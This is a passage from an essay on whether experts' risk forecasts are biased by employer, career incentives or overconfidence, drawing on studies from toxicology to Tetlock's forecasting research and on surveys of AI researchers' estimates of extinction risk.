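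Taken alone, the Canadian gap between employers could be due to chance, because each group had only 37 to 60 people. It is more convincing as a repeat of the larger American gap. Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups also differed in experience. University toxicologists did more research and worked more with animals, while those in industry did more product testing and worked more with humans.

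Slovic and colleagues showed the Canadians the results of four real animal studies of an unnamed chemical. The results left plenty of room for judgement, and only eight people agreed with the official expert panel on all four studies. People who saw more danger in unrelated things, such as crime and street drugs, were slightly more likely to judge the chemical a probable cause of human cancer. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that values influence scientists' views of risk most when they are working at the limits of their expertise. Anyone estimating a p(doom) has to work at those limits.

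### Nuclear waste

*Politics and scientific expertise* (Barke and Jenkins-Smith, 1993) compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers, mainly on nuclear waste. Life scientists saw more risk than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities and in state or local government saw greater risks from nuclear energy and its waste than those working as business consultants, for the federal government or at private laboratories.

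The government scientists were split even though none of them was selling nuclear power. *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, by Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, describes the survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico. Both states had large federal nuclear facilities and had seen fierce political disputes over federal waste. A federal scientist and a state scientist could therefore have had opposing loyalties without either having a financial stake. Their work could also have taught them different things, such as the precautions taken in handling waste or the leaks found when monitoring a state's water.

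Politics seems a weaker explanation here. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology was an important predictor of state legislators' views of the risk, but not of scientists'. This fits the experiments in which judges ignored their politics when deciding legal cases. Scientists may resist political bias on their own subject and still differ according to who employs them. Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear laboratory, paid for the survey, but the results did little to make its side look impartial.

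### Three explanations for the same gap

An employer can change what its staff believe, but people can also choose employers who already share their beliefs, or learn different facts at work. These explanations are hard to separate in the American toxicology survey, where 49% of university toxicologists but only 22% of industry toxicologists thought that a chemical which causes cancer in animals will cause it in humans. If the industry toxicologists started out agreeing with their university colleagues, working in industry would have to have changed the minds of more than half of those who held that view.

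Suppose nobody changes their mind. Out of 1,000 new toxicologists, 400 hold that view and 600 don't. Industry hires 66 of the 400 and 234 of the 600. Then 22% of those in industry hold the view, compared with 48% of everyone else, which is almost exactly what the survey found. This only requires toxicologists who don't hold the view to be about 2.4 times as likely to join industry as those who do, and it is easy to believe that people who distrust chemicals avoid chemical companies.

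The difference could instead come from what people learn. A toxicologist who has seen several chemicals cause tumours in rats, and then found no sign that they harmed factory workers, has a reason to doubt animal studies. A university colleague may not have that experience.

A listener should respond to each explanation differently. If employers change their staff's beliefs, it makes sense to discount what the staff say. If people choose employers who share their beliefs, no individual is less trustworthy for it, but a listener needs to hear from staff at more than one kind of employer. If industry staff know different facts, discounting their view loses information, and it would be better to ask them for the facts. This last explanation is a serious possibility when comparing AI researchers in industry and academia, because staff at AI companies see models before anyone else does.

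We can't tell from field data alone how much each explanation contributes. But the forensic experiment shows that being on a side can change professionals' judgement, because the researchers assigned the sides at random. It would be surprising if years in a job had no such effect.

### Scientists who may understate the danger

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that scientists value restraint and moderation so highly that making a dramatic claim can damage a scientist's credibility, even when the evidence supports it. They called the result "erring on the side of least drama". Critics of climate science often claim the opposite, that grants and attention reward alarm.

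They cited studies of past projections, which showed that official assessments had underestimated some important effects of global warming. They also found overestimates, but fewer. One of their cases was the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, left any future rapid acceleration of ice flow out of its main sea-level projections because the published research gave no agreed basis for estimating it. The omission made the projections look moderate, although nobody had shown that the ice flow would not accelerate.

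This record is better evidence than a comparison between employers in one respect, because it compares scientists' statements with what happened. But it can't show why they erred. The scientists may have feared for their credibility, or they may have had no model they trusted. Several errors in the same direction can also occur without any bias towards caution. If three independent projections are each as likely to be too low as too high, all three will be too low one time in eight. If they instead depend on the same mistaken estimate of how fast the oceans warm, all three will be too low about half the time.

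Scientists can also understate a danger without lowering their own estimates. A panel that reports only what it is 95% sure of will not mention a disaster that it considers 60% likely. That rule is sensible for deciding what counts as an established finding, but readers may take the silence as reassurance. The inexperienced stock analysts had a personal reason to avoid bold statements, whereas these scientists would be following a rule that their profession respects.

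Whether caution improves accuracy depends on the field. Among the *Blue Chip* economists, staying near the consensus usually made forecasts more accurate. In the climate cases it would have made them less accurate, because the consensus was too low. Caution could have either effect on AI researchers' forecasts, whether they avoid dramatic claims or, as Coxon alleged, soften their phrasing for the press. An official report on AI that covers only well-established dangers has the same limitation as the 2007 sea-level projections, and its omission of human extinction shouldn't be read as an estimate that the risk is zero.

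## How experts' long-range predictions have fared in other fields

Researchers could judge the climate projections only because scientists had published them and enough years had passed. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions about politics and economics to check them in the same way on a large scale. Respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and it was hard to tell from their credentials which of them was right.

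### Political experts against simple rules

According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock tracked 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism for about 20 years, and by 2003 had analysed more than 82,000 predictions. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Collins, in a piece also titled *Expert Political judgment*, explains that a typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The expert rated the likelihood of each on a scale from 0 to 10. The Long Now Foundation's 2007 summary of a talk by Tetlock gives a total of only 28,000 forecasts, presumably because each forecast included about three probabilities.

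Someone who knows nothing about a question with three possible answers can give each a probability of one third. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared this to a chimpanzee throwing darts, and the comparison became far better known than the rest of the book. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, writes that the specialists barely beat the chimp. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock recalls that Michael Gove, the British politician who said that Britain had had enough of experts, used the book in the Brexit debate.

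Tetlock thinks reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did. The experts clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful" in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. But specialists struggled to beat experts forecasting outside their own fields, or a simple rule that predicts events at the rate they have happened in the past. If governments lost power in 30% of past elections, the rule gives a 30% chance of that in every future election.

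Being well informed helped forecasters a lot, but specialising further seemed to add very little. Swedroe, in *Foxes More Right Than Hedgehogs*, reports that having a doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made virtually no difference to forecasters' accuracy.

The experts were also overconfident. Events they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. They were evidently unaware of this gap, though their forecasts are still useful to anyone who knows about it.

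### Big ideas and famous names

Tetlock found that how experts reasoned predicted their accuracy better than their qualifications did. He divided them into foxes and hedgehogs, after the Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things and the hedgehog knows one big thing. Foxes, who used many smaller ideas and tolerated exceptions, forecast better than hedgehogs, who applied a single idea to every subject.

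Hedgehogs can hold opposing views. Tetlock's examples in the Knowledge at Wharton interview include free-market libertarians, socialists, environmental "doomsters" and their opposites, the "boomsters". By this standard, someone certain that AI will kill everyone has the same weakness as someone certain that markets will keep it safe.

Famous experts tended to forecast worse than obscure ones, according to Swedroe. Tetlock's explanation is that broadcasters prefer a guest who confidently predicts a coup in Saudi Arabia to one who lists forces on both sides and expects no great change, so experts who want attention have reason to sound like the first guest. The same pattern would appear if experts didn't change their manner and broadcasters picked people who were already overconfident, as in the Rolodex hypothesis about economists. Fame might also make people overconfident. A listener can discount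 fame without knowing which explanation is right, but only the first involves experts distorting a forecast for a reward.

Optimists also tended to be more accurate than pessimists. This is weak evidence that optimists will be more accurate about AI, because the study covered the years in which the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. Pessimists might well have been more accurate if it had covered 1910 to 1930.

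### Excuses after a failed forecast

Tetlock also went back to experts whose predictions had failed and recorded how they explained the failure. This is some of the most direct evidence available on whether experts rationalise about their own subject. CXO Advisory's summary of the book lists three of the main defences: the forecast was wrong only about timing, it very nearly came true, or the expert had bad luck. In earlier work, Tetlock had found that experts who relied heavily on such defences kept most of their confidence after a failure, while those who did not became less confident.

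An expert who makes excuses for a failed prediction can keep much of the confidence he should lose. Suppose he is 70% sure of a theory that gives a regime an 80% chance of collapsing within five years, while a rival theory gives it a 20% chance. If the regime survives, his confidence in his theory should fall to 37%. If he now decides that the theory really implied only a 50% chance of collapse in the first five years, his confidence falls only to 59%. After two or three more such adjustments, he would hardly have to change his mind.

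The expert in this example may also have been overconfident from the start. CXO Advisory reports that experts generally set their probabilities as though their own view were certainly right and other people's views wrong. An expert only 70% sure of the theory should have averaged the two theories' predictions, weighted by how likely each theory was, and given the collapse a 62% chance. Ignoring the rival theory raises that estimate to 80%.

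Excuses for failed forecasts can be true. Regimes do survive by luck, and a forecast that comes true a year late probably deserves some credit. But applying these excuses only to failures suggests rationalisation. A forecaster who thinks that chance saved a regime he expected to fall should be equally ready to admit that chance produced some of his successes. The same test applies to AI forecasters, whether they predicted a disaster that hasn't happened or a limit that AI systems then passed.

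### Why experts' ranges are too narrow

People are overconfident even about things they don't care about, so vanity and ambition don't fully explain overconfidence. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals the same 40 questions. Half were about the university, where the students were the experts, and half were about the technology industry. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

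On questions that asked for a percentage, the experts' ranges contained the answer 44% of the time and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts knew more, and the middle of their ranges was closer to the truth, but they also made the ranges narrower, and the two effects cancelled out.

The made-up figures below show how this works when people forecast the year a technology will arrive and their errors follow a bell curve.

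| | Typical error of best guess | Width of stated range | Range contains the answer | Width needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20 years | 24 years | 45% | 66 years |
| Expert | 10 years | 12 years | 45% | 33 years |

A planner should prefer the expert's best guess, which is twice as good as the novice's, but should also make the expert's range nearly three times as wide.

Experts did somewhat better than students when the questions asked for quantities, such as how many personal computers were shipped in 2001. The experts' ranges contained the true value 43% of the time, compared with 36% for the students. McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to the huge numbers in the technology questions, which made it hard for students to give wide enough ranges, and they expect hit rates to be equal in most cases. They also cite a comparison of professionals and amateurs who forecast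 exchange rates. The professionals' best guesses tended to be better, but both groups' 90% confidence ranges contained the true rate only 40% to 56% of the time.

The wish for a particular answer can't explain these results, because nobody's career depends on what percentage of San Diego's students come from San Diego. McKenzie and his co-authors think people give narrow ranges because they are trying to be informative. For example, "between 1 million and 1 billion" is a safe but useless estimate of Britain's population, as the philosopher Mandelkern points out in a co-written post. Listeners notice at once when a range is too wide to be useful, but they may not learn for years, if ever, that a range was too narrow, and a single miss is weak evidence that it was.

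Status incentives could easily encourage experts to give narrow ranges, since a consultant who says "between 2030 and 2090" will probably not be hired again. But the students who filled in the questionnaire for course credit also gave narrow ranges, and they had no client to please.

Few people expect this. A second group of 136 students predicted that experts would be right about 75% of the time and novices 48%. Their estimate was close for novices but far off for experts. They made the same mistake about fellow students answering questions about their own university. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that a great deal of practice with immediate, clear feedback can reduce overconfidence, but that people rarely get it.

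### Telling overconfidence from motive

Overconfidence alone should produce overestimates and underestimates about equally often. Suppose an expert gives a range for the harm done by each of 100 accidents, and the actual harm falls outside 56 of those ranges. If the ranges are merely too narrow, the harm should be above the range in about 28 cases and below it in about 28. If it is below the range in 50 of the 56, the expert has tended to overestimate harm.

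Even errors that consistently lean in one direction don't prove a motive. The expert may have relied on one bad source throughout, as the climate scientists may have done. Ordinary habits of thought can also bias forecasts. Tetlock says that people tend to expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term, which could make a forecaster with no stake in the answer sound alarmist about next year and complacent about 2050. To find evidence of a motive, researchers need to compare people who gain from different answers, or at least predict beforehand which way a group's interests would bias its forecasts.

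In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated forecasters about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score their answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used these forecasts to test the suspicion that experts exaggerate whatever makes their own field important. If so, people who study the spread of nuclear weapons should overestimate how many countries will get them, and people who study border conflicts should predict too many border changes.

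### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The forecasters estimated the chance that each listed country would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for secessions and border changes. Tetlock's team chose these subjects because they change slowly, which makes them hard but not hopeless to predict. After 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions, involving India, Pakistan and North Korea. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases.

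The table gives Brier scores averaged over all three periods, so lower is better.

| | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 24% | 27% |

Nuclear specialists forecast considerably better than non-specialists, and border specialists did no better. Neither result fits the suspicion that specialists overpredict the events they study to make their field seem important. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the nuclear specialists did so less. They raised fewer false alarms and also missed fewer real cases. Forecasts of border changes were too low on average, among specialists and non-specialists alike.

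This is the most direct test of a career motive in any long-range record described here, and the experts passed it. But Tetlock had promised the forecasters anonymity, so an inflated forecast couldn't have helped anyone's career. The study could therefore detect only exaggeration that experts had come to believe, and might have missed exaggeration they would voice on television. The groups were also small. Only 4 of the 13 people in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists.

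The specialists' advantage on nuclear weapons was larger for more distant dates. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same data, measures how often a forecaster would give a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that didn't. For 25-year forecasts, specialists would rank 97% of such pairs correctly and generalists 89%. Tetlock's team found that specialists kept their lead when only the hardest cases counted. Easy questions may still explain why both scores were so high, since most newspaper readers could have said that Pakistan was likelier than Sweden to build a bomb.

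The researchers also tested the excuse of having been almost right by rescoring everyone's forecasts as if near misses had happened. The only near miss they judged reasonably likely in hindsight was Iran becoming a nuclear power, and counting it as having happened slightly increased the specialists' lead. Counting the failed secessions in Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan as successes still didn't give the border specialists a lead.

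The difference between forecasting nuclear proliferation and forecasting border changes probably comes partly from the physical requirements of building a bomb. A country needs particular materials, machines and several years, and a specialist can find out which countries have the materials and machines. Political scientists know of no similarly dependable signs that a border will move. The parts of a p(doom) about technical trends look more like the nuclear problem, and the parts about how governments would respond look more like the border problem.

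### The forecast that stayed open

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 5% for the next 10 years and 40% for the next 100. The other forecasters said 13% and 42%.

If the risk is the same every decade, a 5% chance per decade compounds to 40% over a century, which is what the specialists said. A 13% chance per decade compounds to 75%, so the others' two answers are inconsistent with a constant risk. Some of them may have expected the danger to fade, but the other long-range forecasts show that people often fail to account for how risk accumulates. Most forecasters who saw at least a 10% chance of some event in the first five years gave lower figures for later dates than a constant risk would imply. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figure. This error leads people to underestimate distant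 dangers even if they have no wish to be reassured.

The specialists' lower estimates scored better because no nuclear war had happened by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues also calculated the scores as if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007. With the same knowledge, the specialists would then have scored worse than the amateurs (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). An unlikely catastrophe can still happen, so we can't tell from one run of history whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky.

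Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile reasonably gave higher chances of war. The correlation rose from 0.55 for forecasts 10 years ahead to 0.77 for forecasts 100 years ahead. Opinions about deterrence had no connection with forecasts of which countries would get the bomb. Forecasters could judge that question from laboratories, reactors and treaties, but they had little besides their general outlook to go on when predicting nuclear war within a century. This fits Slovic's argument that values matter most at the limits of expertise.

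The nuclear specialists were less worried about war than other forecasters were. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that specialists in a later tournament on threats to humanity were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI. Knowing a danger well evidently doesn't push people's estimates in the same direction in every field.

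### What colleagues know about each other

Public fame may be a poor guide because broadcasters choose who becomes famous, so colleagues ought to be better judges. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and similar fields at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants briefly described their training and experience, then privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about their subject. Each group answered five to ten questions with known answers, such as results not yet published.

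The experts' ratings of themselves closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94 in the six workshops. The match was close even where most participants were strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. People with more years of experience tended to be rated higher, as did those with more publications in most groups.

Peer ratings had little to do with who answered accurately. None of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant, and in some workshops the higher-rated people did slightly worse. Burgman and his co-authors conclude that only testing, not peer status, can identify the accurate experts. That may be a little too strong, because the correlations average about 0.2 in favour of the higher-rated experts, an effect the small workshops couldn't reliably detect. If 0.2 were the true figure, the higher-rated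 of two experts would be the more accurate about 56% of the time, which is better than chance but not by enough to settle a disagreement.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a similar exercise with 76 people, most of whom had advised on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. People with the title Professor or Doctor performed no better than the others. Those who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who hadn't. Performance did not clearly differ between people who worked for universities, the government and outside bodies such as consultancies. That is a little reassuring after the surveys of nuclear-waste scientists, whose views of risk differed by employer. But those surveys asked for opinions about danger, while the reef exercise asked questions that the researchers could score against correct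 answers.

The respected experts were no less accurate than the rest, so neither exercise suggests that they were biased. Everyone, including the experts, wrongly assumed that a long career in a subject brings skill at estimating numbers about it. An AI researcher with many citations and a prize may in good faith assume the same about his own p(doom), and his colleagues may agree.

### Forecasts about technology

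Forecasts about technology should be the closest comparison to forecasts about AI, and people have published thousands of them. A grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy wanted to know how far it could trust forecasts of ten years or more. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts to score and commissioned a study of them, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

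Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that can only pass intelligence tests. Other forecasts were precise but depended on statistics that nobody had collected properly. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

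Muehlhauser also found few comparisons between forecasts and the predictions of a simple rule, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy. For example, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 came within about 5% of the actual figure of roughly 6.1 billion. This was easier to predict because most of the adults of 2000 had already been born.

Some of the precise forecasts were far too optimistic. One from 1967 was that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. These figures must refer to nuclear power, since the Community's total capacity was already much more than 3,700 megawatts. In 2000 its successor, the European Union, had well under half the predicted nuclear capacity, even with nine more member countries. People in the nuclear industry clearly stood to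 gain from such forecasts, but this one also came before the oil crises slowed the growth in demand for electricity and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many voters against reactors. A forecaster with nothing to gain could have made much the same mistake by extending the trend.

Experts made the opposite mistake with solar power. For years the International Energy Agency, which advises governments, published outlooks in which annual additions of solar capacity soon levelled off, while actual additions kept rising. Some critics blamed the agency's long association with oil and gas. Another explanation is that its main scenarios assumed governments would do little beyond the policies they had already announced, which would lead any forecaster to low figures.

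In both cases it is easy to think of a motive once the direction of the error is known. If Europe had built all those reactors, critics could have said that caution about nuclear power served the coal industry. The nuclear specialists' record is more informative because Tetlock and his colleagues specified the suspected bias before looking for it. Hardly anyone has done this for technology. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or paid for even the best-known long-range forecasting exercises had apparently never checked their accuracy. Forecasters who could expect no check had little to lose by pleasing whoever had asked for the forecast, but there is too little evidence to show how many did.

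## What surveys of AI researchers show about selection and self-interest

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human extinction as Tetlock's team scored the nuclear specialists' forecasts after 25 years, but surveys can show whether AI researchers' answers vary with their personal stake in the subject. If worry about AI comes mainly from people who have built careers on AI risk, researchers who have hardly thought about the risk should be much less worried.

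The best survey for checking for selection and self-interest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which a research project called AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The survey team looked for everyone who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, and wrote to about 20,000 people. Of these, 2,778 (about 15%) took part.

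In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, project leader Katja Grace explains how her team tried to avoid attracting only people with strong opinions. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team wrote to each researcher individually, offered $50 and sent many reminders.

Most questions went to a random subset of respondents. The mean answer to the question Kauk later used, about extinction or a similar loss of human power, was 16.2%, well above the 5% median, because a minority gave very high figures. About 68% of respondents thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. These worried optimists made up about a third of all respondents, and it is hard to say whether hype or scaremongering would explain their answers.

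AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 survey round. Its subtitle describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Grace was still promising these results in October 2025, so even the newest round reflects researchers' views from about two years ago, before a great deal of progress.

### People who had barely thought about it

AI Impacts asked its 2023 respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. People who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

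This is good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that researchers forecast danger because they benefit from doing so. Someone who can't remember ever thinking about superhuman machines has no reputation for warning about them and no grant for making them safe. If anything, a career in AI gives them a reason to call the technology harmless. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety researchers can't have been more than a small part of the sample.

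Equal medians can hide a difference, though, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If a fifth of each group answers exactly 5%, the median is 5% whether 31% or 49% of the group gives a lower figure. People who had barely thought about AI risk could therefore have been noticeably less worried than the rest, even if both groups had the same median.

They also had little to base an answer on. Some may have chosen 5% to mean "unlikely, but who knows", and others may have picked up a figure from the news. AI Impacts ran the survey in autumn 2023, after ChatGPT's release and after many well-known people had signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. The estimates from respondents with the least reason to exaggerate therefore also tell us the least about the actual risk. Grace makes the more modest claim that such guesses disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI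 worries about extinction.

### People who didn't reply

About 85% of the researchers invited to take the survey summarized in Grace's (2024) online post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* didn't take part. A reader objected in a comment on the post that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

Half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. If only a third of all the researchers invited would have said the same, then roughly 23% of those more worried researchers must have replied, compared with 11% of the others. The more worried researchers would have to be about twice as likely to respond, even though the survey invitation didn't mention the risk.

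It seems unlikely, though not impossible, that researchers' views on extinction risk determined who answered the AI Impacts survey. About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but they could see only the first three pages, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Some people may have recognised AI Impacts and guessed that the survey would ask about extinction, but the 2016 survey, run when hardly anyone had heard of the project, also produced a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

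In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, but women replied only about two-thirds as often as the average. Women also tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with first degrees from Asia replied somewhat less often too, but they gave higher risk estimates, so including more of them would have raised the overall figures. They also expected machines to surpass people at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Neither technical knowledge nor an employer's interests obviously explains this gap.

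### Industry and academia

Company researchers and academics have different employers to please, but in 2023 both groups gave median risks of at least 5%, so the companies' staff evidently weren't dismissing the danger. AI Impacts made this comparison to check whether people who recognised its name had raised the results. Its FAQ reports only that every group's median reached 5%, so the groups could still differ moderately.

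Employers' interests may matter more on questions about money. Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey, led from University College London, that asked whether AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available data. Among people working in the AI industry, 25% said yes, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics studying AI agreed with the public, and were even more likely to say that companies should need the creator's explicit permission. The gap between industry and the public is consistent with self-interest, but it is small, and most industry respondents didn't choose the answer that would be cheapest for their employers.

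*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies about explosive growth, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement.

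Self-interest could explain this, because explosive growth would make the companies' work very important and their shares very valuable. But researchers at these companies also see new systems before academics do, and people who expect explosive growth have more reason to join such a company. These explanations may become even harder to separate. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies and governments to keep more of the systems that are best at coding and research for internal use, which would make it harder for academics to judge whether their colleagues in industry know something they don't.

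Opinions about the pace of AI offer a different test of self-interest, since most AI researchers' pay and status grow with their field. Researchers who want slower progress are probably not arguing for their own financial benefit, unless they work on AI safety. In the 2023 survey, about 35% of researchers preferred slower progress, a similar share preferred faster progress, and 27% were content with the current speed, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community is*. Three times as many researchers wanted "much faster" progress as wanted "much slower" progress.

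Support for slowing down may have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked a different question, about what speed of AI progress in general would be better for humanity's future, so the results aren't directly comparable. How much the new majority means also depends on whom the organisers invited and who replied. A majority would be much less surprising among people who had already signed a petition about AI risk than among all published AI researchers.

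### The funding of the survey

Critics have also accused the survey's organisers of having a stake in the results. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with available resources and treats AI as a threat to human existence. Some researchers suspected the movement had influenced how AI Impacts framed its questions.

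Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that opinions within AI Impacts vary more than people think. In the FAQ, she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. She also says it would be strange to spend about $100,000 reducing bias by paying respondents, and then reintroduce it to satisfy a funder.

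The point about paying respondents is decent evidence of good faith. The point about easy money is weaker, because funders can influence what the public hears even if nobody tries to please them. Money may be easy to find because the funders already care about extinction. If they pay for surveys about extinction and nobody pays for equally large surveys about privacy, the public will hear more about extinction even if every survey is honest. Sponsored drug trials have a similar problem, since a company can choose a question that favours its drug and still run the trial properly.

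Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take part. He objected that for some questions, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build machines able to outperform humans at every task. That is a fair complaint about those questions, but it doesn't explain the 5% median on the extinction question, because that question refers to "future AI advances" without making any such assumption.

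Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam raised a stronger objection. He took part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. The question behind the 5% figure covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low. A headline that AI researchers see a 5% chance of everyone dying therefore overstates what they said.

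Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised AI Impacts for leaving the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. Researchers there might well be more concerned about discrimination than extinction. Mitchell was invited to take part, but she ignores emails from strangers asking for more work. She suspected that other busy, senior people do the same, which would leave the survey with too many junior researchers.

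Surveys that find less worry are open to equal suspicion. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not", describes the University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. The survey team also has opinions, and Tech Brew quotes its complaint that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out other researchers. Grace, who is not a neutral judge, considers the survey's method weaker than her own, partly because only 4% of the people invited replied.

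Both surveys could be right, because a researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and still spend more time worrying about misinformation. More than half of AI Impacts' respondents thought false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

### How firmly researchers hold these numbers

AI Impacts put similar questions to different random groups in different words, and the wording sometimes changed the answers a great deal.

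| Question in 2023 | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| When is there a 50% chance that machines can outdo people at everything? | At every task: 2047 | In every occupation: 2116 |
| How long until there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task? | Respondents name a year for each probability: 17 years | Respondents give a probability for each year: 34 years |
| How likely is extinction or severe disempowerment? | Through any advances in AI: 5% | Through people's inability to control AI: 10% |

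These answers are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job at about the same time, not 69 years later. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The extinction medians may exaggerate the inconsistency, because when many people answer 5% or 10%, a small difference in opinion can move the median between those two values.

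Grace and colleagues suggest some explanations for the 69-year gap. Respondents were told to assume that science continues without major disruption when answering about tasks, but not when answering about occupations. Some may also have thought about when companies would actually replace their staff, although the questions were only about feasibility. But a gap of more than sixty years also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

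Surveys that repeat the same wording can still reveal real changes of opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047. That 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year difference between the results of the two wordings used in 2023. But even the wording that produced later dates gave a forecast of 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined forecast in 2022, so researchers really had come to expect this sooner.

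The FAQ also discusses an experiment in which Karger and colleagues told people about rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to estimate the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about one in twenty million.

Grace doubts that AI researchers who wrote 5% meant anything that small, because they could have written 0% or 1%. She notes that nobody seems to have replicated the result, and that people who have thought more about AI risk don't give lower figures. These replies are reasonable, and AI researchers may be harder to sway than the people in that experiment. But it would still be unwise to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as a serious disagreement or to look for a motive behind it.

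People with no firm estimate have little to defend, so pride probably doesn't distort their forecasts much. But a wish or an employer's outlook could shift their estimates without their noticing. The forensic experts showed more bias on the scoring tool that left more to their judgement, and few questions depend on judgement as much as the chance of human extinction does.

The survey also offers a weak test of herding. Models of reputation predict that experts will cluster around a respectable estimate when nobody can check their forecasts, but many of the AI researchers put the probability of extinction well above the median of 5%. They had no audience to impress in a survey, though, and might sound more alike in public. Many also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how much their views on when machines would surpass people differed from the typical researcher's,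 only 10% said "a lot", although the forecasts varied widely.

### Groups that chose themselves

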